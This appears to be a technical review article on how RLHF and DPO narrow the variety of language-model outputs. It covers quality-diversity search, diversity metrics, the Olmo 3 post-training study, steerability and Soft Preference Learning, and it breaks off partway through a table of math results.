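# Learning diversity measures from human feedback to counter mode collapse in preference training

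## What preference training and quality-diversity search do

Preference optimization trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Raters pick the better of two answers to the same request, and developers adjust the model to give more answers like the ones raters pick. The method helped turn language models from text predictors into assistants. It also tends to make a model's answers more alike, an effect researchers call mode collapse.

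Quality-diversity search comes from evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that develops solutions by repeated random variation and selection. It looks for the best solution of each kind instead of the single best solution overall, so a run produces a collection of solutions.

### Preference training

The best-known form of preference optimization is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes it in three phases. First, developers fine-tune a pre-trained language model on good demonstrations to get a reference model. Second, they sample pairs of answers from the reference model, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). Third, they train the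 language model to produce answers with a high r.

To get from choices to numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that one item beats another:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The probability that a person prefers one answer to the other depends only on the gap between their rewards. A gap of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

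In the last phase the language model, written π, maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of the reference model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on, and because the trained model could otherwise collapse onto single high-reward answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. It expresses the reward through the trained model's own probabilities and fits those to the recorded choices.

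The objective's exact solution shows how much variety the penalty protects. The ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). For example, suppose a user asks for a weekend trip and there are four possible answers. A and B both suggest a beach, C suggests the mountains, and D suggests a city. The reference model gives each answer a probability of 25%, and the invented quality scores below serve as the rewards.

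| Answer | Kind of trip | Quality | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | beach | 0.9 | 31% | 70% |
| B | beach | 0.8 | 28% | 26% |
| C | mountains | 0.6 | 23% | 3.5% |
| D | city | 0.3 | 17% | 0.2% |

With the strong penalty, the model stays close to its starting distribution. With the weak penalty, beach trips rise from half of all answers to 96%, even though C is a decent suggestion. This distribution maximizes the objective, so the result is not an optimization error.

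*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that under common settings, including a low β, the target distribution is itself concentrated. If two answers earn equal rewards and the reference model favors one of them nine to one, the exact solution keeps that ratio. Disagreement among raters can add to the concentration, because RLHF overrepresents the majority's preference, as *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves.

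### Quality-diversity search

The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced. The user supplies a performance measure and a few features along which solutions should differ. For robot designs, performance might be speed, and the features might be height and weight. The user cuts each feature into intervals, and every combination of intervals (tall and light, short and heavy) becomes one cell of a map. That map, with the best solution found so far in each cell, is the archive. The search then runs as follows:

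1. Generate a batch of random solutions, measure the performance and features of each, and place each in the cell that its features indicate. If several land in one cell, keep the best.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its occupant, either by random mutation or by combining it with another solution.
3. Measure the performance and features of the new solution.
4. Store it if its cell is empty or if it outperforms the occupant. Otherwise discard it.
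5. Go back to step 2 until the computing budget runs out.

Candidates compete locally, so a heavy robot has to beat only other heavy robots of its height, and a light, fast one can never replace it. The archive is also the population, the set of candidates that the search keeps and develops side by side. Its structure ensures that its members differ, at least on the chosen features.

A map for the four trip suggestions could have four cells: beach, mountains, city and countryside. Keeping the top two answers by quality leaves A and B, which are both beaches. The archive instead keeps A, C and D and leaves the countryside cell empty, because A is better than B in the beach cell and C and D are the only answers in their cells.

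An archive's coverage is the share of its cells that are filled, here 3/4. Its QD score is the sum of quality over the filled cells, here 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8. On the same map, the pair A and B would have a coverage of 1/4 and a QD score of 0.9, because they fall in the same cell and the archive keeps only A.

The archive also kept D, a poor suggestion. *Quality Diversity* (2016), which sets out the QD score, states the assumption behind this, that all parts of the feature space are equally important. That is reasonable for a designer who wants to know what is possible, but less obviously right for an assistant with one user and one reply to give. A method built on archives would need a minimum quality threshold to avoid showing that user suggestions like D.

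Coverage alone can make a search look better than it is. *Quality Diversity* tested simulated wheeled robots in mazes and sorted their driving into 1,024 cells by the direction each robot mostly faced in each fifth of its run. On the easiest maze, three of the 20 MAP-Elites runs filled every cell but scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 out of a possible 1,024,000. Many of their cells held robots that drove around inside a dead end.

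The same experiments also show what happens when the features are badly chosen, which matters more for language models. On the two harder mazes, searches that spread out over facing directions were worse at reaching the goal than a search for performance alone. Searches that spread out over end positions were better, because a robot that keeps ending up in new places eventually reaches the goal. Searches that used both kinds of feature were among the best on QD score in all three mazes. These are toy problems, but they show that not every kind of diversity pressure helps.

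In both studies, the researchers defined the features by hand. Height and end position are easy to define, but the differences between two stories or two pieces of advice are not. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore learned the features from people's judgments.

Quality-diversity search is closely related to open-endedness research, which studies processes that keep producing new and interesting things without settling on a final answer, with natural evolution as the model case. Researchers in this field keep populations because the path to a good solution often passes through worse-looking ones, which a search that keeps only its current best would discard. Nobody can tell in advance which of them will be useful. Novelty search, an earlier algorithm, drops the objective and rewards solutions only for differing from earlier ones. In some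 deceptive mazes, it finds the goal where searches that follow the objective consistently fail. Mouret and Clune describe a related benefit within an archive, "goal switching", in which a changed copy of one cell's solution becomes the best yet for a distant cell. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches that each targeted a single cell.

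### "Which is better?" and "which are more alike?"

Preference data cannot show which cell of an archive an answer belongs in, because the judgments used in RLHF record only which of two answers is better. Ding and colleagues collect similarity judgments instead. They show an evaluator three items and ask whether the second or the third is more like the first.

If we add a fifth trip suggestion, E, a city trip with quality 0.8, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that it beats every other answer as often as B does. A well-fitted reward model gives B and E the same score, and from equal starting probabilities the trained model produces them equally often. But people asked whether B or E is more like A will say B, because A and B are both beach trips. If B were the city trip and E the beach trip, every expected win rate would stay the same, but people would pick E as more like A. The same preference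 data fit both arrangements, so we can't tell from any amount of it which one is right. We also can't tell whether A or B is good from knowing that they are alike.

A reward model is a large network that reads the full text, so it may represent beaches and cities differently. But the training objective depends only on the final score, so any such distinction is a by-product. A record of who made each choice could be more useful. If people who liked A also tended to like B, their shared tastes would hint at kinds of trip. The usual method loses this information because it pools everyone's choices and fits a single reward to them.

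### Mode collapse and the ways to measure it

Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few kinds of answer even though other good answers exist. (In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution.) *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with jokes: five people asked for one will probably tell five different jokes, while a language model asked repeatedly often returns variations on the same few. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of 105 language models, credits the pseudonymous writer Janus with first describing the effect in models trained with RLHF.

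A loss of variety counts as mode collapse only when the model stops giving good answers. A model that stops giving wrong answers also becomes less varied, but that is not a problem. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) accordingly describes a model that suppresses "equally valid alternatives". *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) counts a model as collapsed when its outputs resemble one another more than a target's outputs do, and finds that some models are instead too diverse. A diversity figure is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the figure for the reference model or for a group of people.

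Researchers produce such figures in several ways, and the choice affects the verdict.

The **distinct n-grams** metric divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a set of outputs by the total number of n-grams. It takes little compute, but it measures only wording. That is a serious limit here, because Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found models whose phrasing stayed varied or became more varied while the meanings of their outputs converged.

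**Embedding distance.** An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby lists. The usual metric is the average distance over all pairs of outputs. This average rises more slowly as variety grows. If outputs fall evenly into two completely different kinds, the average distance between two random draws is 0.5. With four kinds it is 0.75, and with eight it is 0.875.

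**Vendi score.** *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduces a metric without that defect. It uses a matrix K of the similarities between each pair of n outputs, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), the exponential of their entropy. This is the effective number of different outputs, which is 1 if all are identical and n if all are completely different. If trips count as identical when they share a cell and completely different when they don't, A and B together score 1, and the archive of A, C and D scores 3. All four answers score 2.8 rather than 3 because beaches make up half of the set.

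**Count of distinct answers.** Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names does not count. They labeled 1,100 pairs of answers and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them, which reached 79% accuracy on the remaining 100. The metric is the number of groups the classifier sorts a model's answers into. In ten tries, GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct answers on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76, and the very small Llama-3.2-1B gave 6.74. All three models are now old, and a higher count alone is no reason to prefer a model. GPT-4o scored 3.27 out of 10 on the paper's combined measure and Llama-3.2-1B scored 2.81. That measure credits an answer's quality only if no equivalent answer came earlier.

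Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 embedding-based metrics. They tested whether each metric correctly ordered datasets that differed in only one respect: the number of categories, how evenly items were spread across them, or how far apart the categories were. Average pairwise distance, the most popular choice, did worse than several alternatives. Its rank correlation with the true order was about half as high on Wikipedia sentences as on simulated data. A graph-based entropy measure did best overall, and they recommend the Vendi score next. But each dataset held 10,000 items, while tests for mode collapse often use about ten answers to one prompt, so the ranking of metrics may not carry over.

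When Su and colleagues switched to an embedding model built to register writing style, none of the metrics could track diversity of meaning. Taking an average or an entropy cannot restore a distinction that the underlying similarity function leaves out. MAP-Elites similarly depends on the features someone chose to define its cells.

Human similarity judgments could supply the missing distinctions. A diversity measure learned from them could be used in the training objective, without an archive, to reward answers that differ from one another. Alternatively, quality-diversity search could maintain a population in an archive whose cells are defined either by hand or by the learned measure. It is an open question which of these approaches, if any, would make preference optimization less likely to settle on one kind of answer.

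## Where post-training loses diversity: the Olmo 3 models

The case for adding a diversity measure to preference training rests on the premise that this training reduces diversity. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) gave early support for this premise. On summarization, RLHF made a model's answers less varied, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. But the study found no meaningful difference on instruction following, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes.

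Preference training is only one stage of post-training, the work developers do on a model after pre-training. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, which produces the reference model. Comparing a finished chat model with its base model cannot show which stage removed the variety, so Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity after each stage.

### Three lineages from one base model

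The study used Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every training stage. It covers 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each: the base model and three lineages descended from it.

- Think (three checkpoints) writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs and then reinforcement learning (RL) follow.
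- Instruct (three checkpoints) answers directly. It goes through the same stages, but its 2.2 million SFT examples come from a wider range of sources, and its DPO stage uses about 260,000 pairs.
- RL-Zero (six checkpoints) skips SFT and DPO. Developers applied RL directly to the base model, with rewards for math, code, instruction following or a general mix.

Karouzos and colleagues gave each model 15 tasks, ranging from school math to story writing, and sampled 16 answers per prompt. They removed the reasoning traces and measured the average embedding distance between the final answers. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

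| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Both full lineages lose the most diversity at SFT, before the model has seen any preference data. In the Think lineage, DPO has little effect on diversity.

DPO still reduces diversity, especially in Instruct. Think enters the DPO stage with 38% of its original diversity and loses about a tenth of that, while Instruct enters with 62% and loses more than a third. Think probably loses less because, as Karouzos and colleagues explain, when a model has already collapsed, the preferred and rejected answers in a pair are both close to its usual answer, so DPO has little left to suppress.

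Instruct's SFT stage starts from the Think SFT model, not the base model, so the −38 in the Instruct row is the net result of two rounds of SFT. Diversity fell to 38% of the base level in the first round, then rose to 62% in the second, which used broader data. The recovery is encouraging for anyone hoping to reverse a collapse, but the shared first round means that the two lineages are not independent experiments.

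The average over all 15 tasks hides a difference between open-ended tasks and the rest. Four of the tasks are open-ended: general instructions, stories, conversations about contested values, and requests from real users. On these, Instruct's diversity is down 56% on average after SFT and falls only another 9 points at DPO. On the other 11 tasks, which include summarization, math and code, DPO removes 28 points. DPO thus removes more diversity where variety is less valuable, although this may be because SFT had left less to remove on the open-ended tasks.

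The RL-Zero models kept much of their diversity because they had not moved far from the base model, but they also learned much less than Instruct and Think. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they answer 50% to 61% correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A later code variant, trained for longer, is an exception. Its first-try success on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, while its overall diversity on that benchmark rose slightly.

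Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the data. The narrow two-teacher data are a plausible cause, because SFT trains a model to match the distribution of its examples, and two related teachers cover a small range of answers. But the lineages also differ in answer format and starting point, and nobody retrained a model with only the number of teachers changed. The study also didn't apply DPO directly to the base model, so it cannot show how much preference training would narrow a model that still had all of its variety.

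The result still changes what a fix has to do. The exact solution keeps the reference model's ratios between equally rewarded answers, so a kind of answer that SFT has cut to 1% of outputs stays at 1% even if it earns the same reward as the others. The penalty for drifting from the reference model then preserves the collapse. A bonus for unusual answers is also limited, because it can only apply to answers the model produces, and an answer with a 1% probability appears in only about 15% of batches of 16.

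### How far the study bears on human preferences

The Olmo 3 preference data don't come directly from people. Karouzos and colleagues list pairs judged by a GPT model among the Instruct data, name only a recipe called Delta Learning for the Think pairs, and mention no human raters for either. The RL rewards are verifiable, meaning a program checks whether the answer is correct or meets the stated requirements. The results show how DPO and RL affected one family of models trained with these signals. Human raters' tastes may narrow a model more, less, or in other directions, so the 4% and 23% figures don't measure how much diversity is lost by learning from human preferences.

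### Better stories, fewer kinds

A loss of variety is hardest to defend in creative writing. The base model's 16 stories per prompt have a Vendi score of 6.9, so they are about as varied as seven completely different stories. The final models in both full lineages score 2.6. Karouzos and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mini compare each model's stories with the base model's.

| Model | Effective number of stories, out of 16 | Win rate against base |
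|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.9 | n/a |
| Think after SFT | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think after DPO | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think after RL | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct after DPO | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct after RL | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero variants | 6.7 to 7.0 | 49% to 55% |

Most of the gain in quality and most of the loss in variety happen at SFT. The later stages reduce the number of kinds of story by a few tenths and add at most a few points of win rate. The win rate is so lopsided that many of the base model's seven kinds of story must be bad, but stories have no answer key for separating the good kinds from the bad. The drop from 6.9 to 2.6 is therefore an upper estimate of the valuable variety that training removed, and how far it overstates the loss is unknown. The judge is also a language model, and Karouzos and colleagues warn that such judges have known limitations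 in judging creative work.

On the same task, however, the wording becomes more varied. A length-adjusted count of distinct n-grams rises from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the average embedding distance falls from 0.54 to 0.20.

A third metric complicates this. Karouzos and colleagues ran pairs of answers through a classifier that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. A score of 0 means that the answers imply one another, 1 means that they are neutral, and anything above 1 means that they tend to conflict. For conversations about contested values, embedding distance falls by 78% between the base model and the final Think model, but the contradiction score only falls from 1.09 to 1.04. The model may still take different positions in similar language, or it may just be incoherent. The researchers could not tell which, and the Vendi score can't help because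 it uses the same embeddings as the distance measure. Neither embedding distance nor the contradiction score was fitted to readers' judgments of how different these answers are.

### Removed errors and lost answers

Where answers can be marked right or wrong, researchers can separate a useful loss of variety from a harmful one. Karouzos and colleagues did this for six tasks by computing the average embedding distance over all 16 answers, then over only the correct ones. If training merely removes wrong answers, the first average falls but the second does not. A fall in the second means that the correct answers have also become less varied, which is the harmful loss.

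The share of the diversity drop that comes from real narrowing among correct answers depends heavily on the task. The paper puts it at 83.4% on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow formatting instructions. The figure is 57% to 64% for math, 38% for the programming benchmark MBPP, and less than 10% for HumanEval.

The paper's table of averages doesn't reproduce all of these figures. On MBPP, the distance over all answers falls by 0.202, from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in Think. Among correct answers it falls by 0.132, from 0.196 to 0.064. The real narrowing is therefore 65% of the total, not 38%. The same calculation for Instruct gives 62%. On IFEval the averages give 95% for Think and 91% for Instruct. The researchers may have averaged over prompts or models differently, but the paper does not explain the gap. In both versions IFEval has the most real narrowing and HumanEval the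 least. The MBPP figure is too uncertain to support a claim that most of the loss there is error removal.

On HumanEval, the average distances among correct answers are also hard to compare because they cover different problems for each model. The distance can be computed only for problems with at least two correct answers, and the base model solves just 14% of the problems in 16 tries, while the final Instruct model solves 98%. The base model's average probably covers the easy problems, which may have fewer correct solutions.

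Losing diversity among correct answers can make majority voting less effective. This common way to improve accuracy samples many answers and takes the most frequent one, and it works best when the samples don't all share the same mistake. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a version of Think with its reasoning switched off both get about 49% right on the first try. The RL-Zero model has twice the diversity among correct answers, and it gains 15 points from majority voting, compared with 7 for the Think model.

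### Counting only the good answers

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) also takes quality into account but reaches the opposite conclusion. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, it finds that preference-tuned models keep more diversity among high-quality outputs. If that holds generally, a user who wants several good options would do better with the preference-trained model than with the base model, contrary to what the usual comparison suggests.

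The Olmo 3 figures show how both verdicts can be right. On GSM8K, every model finds the correct answer to at least 94% of problems in 16 tries, so post-training does not extend the range of problems solved. The base model's correct answers are also more varied, with a Vendi score of 1.7 against 1.3 for Think. On HumanEval, the base model produces no correct program for 86% of the problems. A measure that gives no credit for those problems would favor the trained models by a wide margin, even though their correct programs resemble one another. The verdict therefore depends on how often the base model produces something good and on whether the measure counts its failures as zero or leaves them out.

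Quality-filtered diversity is therefore the better target for preference training, but it requires judging both whether an answer is good enough and whether it differs from the other good ones. Test programs can make the first judgment for code, but neither judgment is readily available for stories or advice.

### Models that are too varied

To tell collapsed models from overly diverse ones, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares their answers with people's answers to the same questions. It defines the collision probability as the chance that two independent answers to a prompt coincide, or more generally their expected similarity, and divides the model's figure by that of the people:

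R = C(model) / C(people)

A ratio above 1 means mode collapse. At a ratio of 2, for example, the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. A ratio below 1 means over-dispersion, where the model's answers vary more than people's.

Suppose 70% of people choose a beach trip and 30% choose the mountains. Two people then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If a model picks the beach 90% of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.82, so R = 0.82/0.58 = 1.41. A model that picks each option with equal probability has R = 0.5/0.58 = 0.86 and is over-dispersed.

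The tests covered four small instruction-trained models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which is clear collapse. On CodeNet, a collection of programs that people wrote for coding problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, on both sides of the human level of 1. Further SFT on human answers moved the ratios toward 1 from both directions.

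The accompanying theory explains why SFT does not have to narrow a model. The gap between the model's collision probability and the target's is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. If the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. A model that imitates its examples closely enough must therefore become about as varied as they are. This fits the Olmo 3 results well. The Think model became narrow after imitating two teachers, then regained some variety when its training continued on broader sources.

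More data won't help preference training in the same way. The same paper points out that the concentration is built into preference objectives, so it persists however much preference data developers collect.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether a model gives the same kinds of answer as people, only whether its answers vary as much. A model that chooses the mountains 70% of the time and the beach 30% has an R of exactly 1, even though it reverses people's preferences.

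### Whether prompting can bring the lost answers back

A collapsed model may still be able to produce the answers it no longer gives by default. If so, a user could get them by asking, and the damage would be smaller than the diversity figures suggest.

Karouzos and colleagues changed the prompt so that the Think models skipped their reasoning. They conclude that this recovers no diversity and that the collapse is in the model's weights. That is right for most of the tasks, but their tables show exceptions in summarization. On summaries of Reddit posts, the average distance doubles from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rises from 0.091 to 0.220, against 0.279 for the base model. The summaries also get worse. The share that GPT-4.1 mini prefers to the reference summaries falls from 38% to 13% on Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% on news articles.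 Some of the added variety probably comes from poor summarizing.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) asked models directly for the missing view. They distinguish a model's default, the answer it gives when nobody specifies a perspective, from its steerability, how well it adopts a perspective on request. A narrow default is tolerable if the model remains steerable. For example, a recipe assistant can suggest meat dishes as long as it switches when a user turns out to be vegan.

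They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers that express opposite values, such as individual choice and group loyalty. For each of six value dimensions, they trained one copy of a model toward each side, for a total of 12 runs per setup. They then tested the models on new questions, including questions about work and family, topics they had left out of training.

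After SFT, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side by default on every held-out question from the topics it had trained on. The share of multiple-choice questions on which it followed instructions to take either side fell from 88% to 0.9%, because it picked the trained answer whatever it was told. In free-text answers, its compliance with requests for the opposing view fell much less, from 6.28 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale where 7 means full compliance and 4 means the instruction had no effect. The model could still argue for the opposing view, so the multiple-choice figure greatly overstates the loss.

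Preference training also reduced diversity. In DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini, the diversity of default answers collapsed almost completely at every setting, but steerability depended on the penalty for drifting from the original model. It stayed above 80% with a strong penalty (β = 2) and dropped below 25% with a weak one (β = 0.05). These runs show that a model can stop giving a perspective by default and still give it on request.

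RLHF left Llama-3.1 less compliant in free text than SFT had. Compliance, averaged over requests for both sides, was between 4.3 and 5.5, compared with 5.85 after SFT. The RLHF numbers are less reliable because at some settings a third of the free-text answers were malformed. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the preference labels to simulate disagreement, the weakest penalty still produced a default on the trained side for 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous labels.

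This test is deliberately one-sided. The researchers derived the preference labels from the side they wanted to train, so no live raters took part, and they trained each setup only once. On survey questions where American political or religious groups disagree, the original model was already hard to steer and the losses were smaller, with steerability falling from 46% to 31% on politics and from 42% to 32% on religion.

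The repair that worked is more suggestive for learned diversity measures. Dierking and colleagues trained the collapsed SFT models to identify which of two answers expresses a given view. Steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%, while the models still defaulted to the trained side on 90% of questions. Like a similarity judgment, the new task concerns an answer's kind rather than its quality. Learning to distinguish kinds of answers restored access to those that training on a single favored side had cut off. However, the new questions were worded much like the steering test, so part of the gain may come from practice on a similar task. Free-text compliance also recovered, though one of the 12 models gave valid answers only 21% of the time.

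Restoring access does not widen the default, so Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty to the RLHF objective. A developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training penalizes the model for departing from that distribution. The researchers prove that the best solution changes only how often each perspective appears and keeps the mix of answers within each perspective the same as under RLHF alone.

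In the trip example with a weak penalty, beaches made up 96% of suggestions. A strict target of one third each for beach, mountains and city would cut the two beach answers to 24% and 9%, keeping their ratio, and raise the mountains to 33%. The model would also give the poor city suggestion a third of the time, so a developer would want a looser target or a quality threshold. In two preliminary experiments, a model moved closer to its target on one value dimension while RLHF pushed it to one side on another. Both experiments needed a developer to name the perspectives in advance and a language model to judge which one each answer expressed.

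## Diverse Preference Learning: why preference training favors the majority answer

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell trace the loss of variety to the RLHF objective itself, which can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers. They propose a fix that requires neither a prepared list of perspectives nor a measure of how similar two answers are.

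### From 60% of raters to 98% of answers

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a beach trip to a mountain trip, and the reference model suggests each of them half the time. The Bradley-Terry model fits these choices best when its predicted win rate equals the observed share p, which fixes the gap between the two rewards:

r(beach) − r(mountains) = log(p / (1 − p)) = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

The exact solution weights each answer by π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and here the equal reference probabilities cancel. Dividing a logarithm by β is the same as raising its argument to the power 1/β, so

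π(beach) = p^(1/β) / (p^(1/β) + (1 − p)^(1/β))

At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so odds of 1.5 to 1 among raters become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model outputs the beach 98% of the time. The reward model predicts the 60/40 split exactly, so the exaggeration comes from dividing its rewards by a small β.

Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.01, a 51% majority is enough to produce the same 98%. At 0.1, the probability of an answer that 20% of raters prefer drops to about one in a million. The effect extends beyond contested opinions to word choice. If raters slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the ideal model uses that word nearly all the time.

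In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues had used the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which minority preferences all but vanish. They proposed an entropy-based regularizer to make the model favor each answer in the same proportion as the raters do. Slocum and colleagues say this earlier work did not test the idea on open-ended generation.

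*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. This looks like a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but an answer's probability could still fall to one in a million, and a user who asks for ten suggestions would almost certainly never see it.

Setting β to 1 would restore the 60% in this example. But β also controls how strongly the reference model influences the trained model. If the reference model suggests the beach 90% of the time, the trained model at β = 1 suggests it 93% of the time, so the raters' opinions have little effect.

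### Splitting the penalty in two

The KL penalty is the difference of two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the trained model, −Σ π(y) log π(y), which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y), which is high when the model gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. The standard objective multiplies both by β, so a developer who lowers β to give the raters' preferences more weight also lowers the bonus for variety.

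Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the two terms separate weights:

E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

To find the optimum, take the derivative with respect to π(y), add a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and set the result to zero:

r(y) − α(log π(y) + 1) + β log π_ref(y) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

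Setting α = β recovers ordinary RLHF. (The proof in the paper's appendix has a sign error in the cross-entropy term, but it arrives at this solution.) In the trip example, the exponent on the raters' shares is now 1/α. With β held at 0.1, the beach gets the following shares:

| α | α/β | Share of beach suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 1 | 98% |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 88% |
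| 0.4 | 4 | 73% |
| 1 | 10 | 60% |

When α = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. Slocum and colleagues extend the result to more than two answers, as long as a Bradley-Terry-type model can represent the raters' preferences.

The exponent on the reference model also shrinks. At α = 1 and β = 0.1 it is 0.1, which reduces a nine-to-one ratio in the reference model to 1.25 to 1. The beach then gets 65%, compared with 93% under ordinary RLHF at β = 1. This could undo some of the narrowing from supervised fine-tuning. If one of two equally rewarded kinds of answer is down to 1% in the reference model, the SPL optimum raises it to 39%. But the same exponent also raises the probability of bad answers that the reference model had rightly made rare. Only the reward model can then keep them out, and it is least reliable on unfamiliar answers.

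Matching the raters' split is also not obviously the right goal for a model. In HH-RLHF, the preference dataset used in some of the experiments, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues cite work that attributes much of this to random error. If the 40% who chose the mountains had misread the question, amplifying the majority would correct their error, as a vote does. The formula treats minority tastes and mistakes the same way. In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1.

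### How this differs from raising the temperature

Developers can already easily get more varied text by raising the sampling temperature. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and sampling at temperature t raises each candidate token's probability to the power 1/t, then rescales so that the probabilities at that step sum to 1. SPL's optimum has a similar form, but the power applies to the probability of the whole answer. It is the ordinary DPO optimum raised to the power β/α and rescaled, so α/β acts as a "global temperature".

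The two can give quite different results. Suppose a model opens with "beach" 84% of the time and then names one of four beaches with equal probability, so each beach gets 21%. It opens with "mountains" the other 16% of the time and always names the same resort. At a global temperature of 2, each beach gets 20.5% and the resort gets 17.9%, so the order is unchanged. At a token temperature of 2, the resort becomes the most common answer at 30%, while each beach falls to 17%. Slocum and colleagues count the preserved order as an advantage, since the answers most raters prefer remain the most likely. (In this example, though, token temperature does more for the mountains.)

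Raising the token temperature also makes unsuitable tokens more likely. If 1,000 such tokens together have 0.1% of the probability at each step, a temperature of 1.4 raises their share to about 5%. After 50 steps, 92% of answers contain at least one of them, compared with 5% at a temperature of 1. One of the paper's sample stories at a temperature of 1.4 breaks down into fragments of code and foreign words.

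The formula alone does not explain why SPL avoids this, since a global temperature also makes garbled answers more likely. The training data probably help, because SPL learns from pairs of mostly readable texts, which don't directly reward gibberish.

### What the trained models did

For general chat, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on HH-RLHF and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 new prompts. They compared SPL with DPO at raised token temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. SPL had the better trade-off in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. In six of the nine, it also beat DPO combined with filters that drop unlikely tokens. Two of the three diversity measures were ratings by GPT-4o mini, and some of its ratings fell at the highest temperatures because it tended to rate poor answers as less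 diverse.

Math problems give a cleaner test, because a program can check the final answer. The researchers sampled up to 128 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Training and sampling | GSM8K hard, 1 attempt | GSM8K hard, 128 attempts | MATH hard, 128 attempts | GSM8K medium, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
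| DPO | 1.4% | 48.8% | 28.0% | 85.3% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 1.2% | 54.1% | 30.6% | 80.2% |
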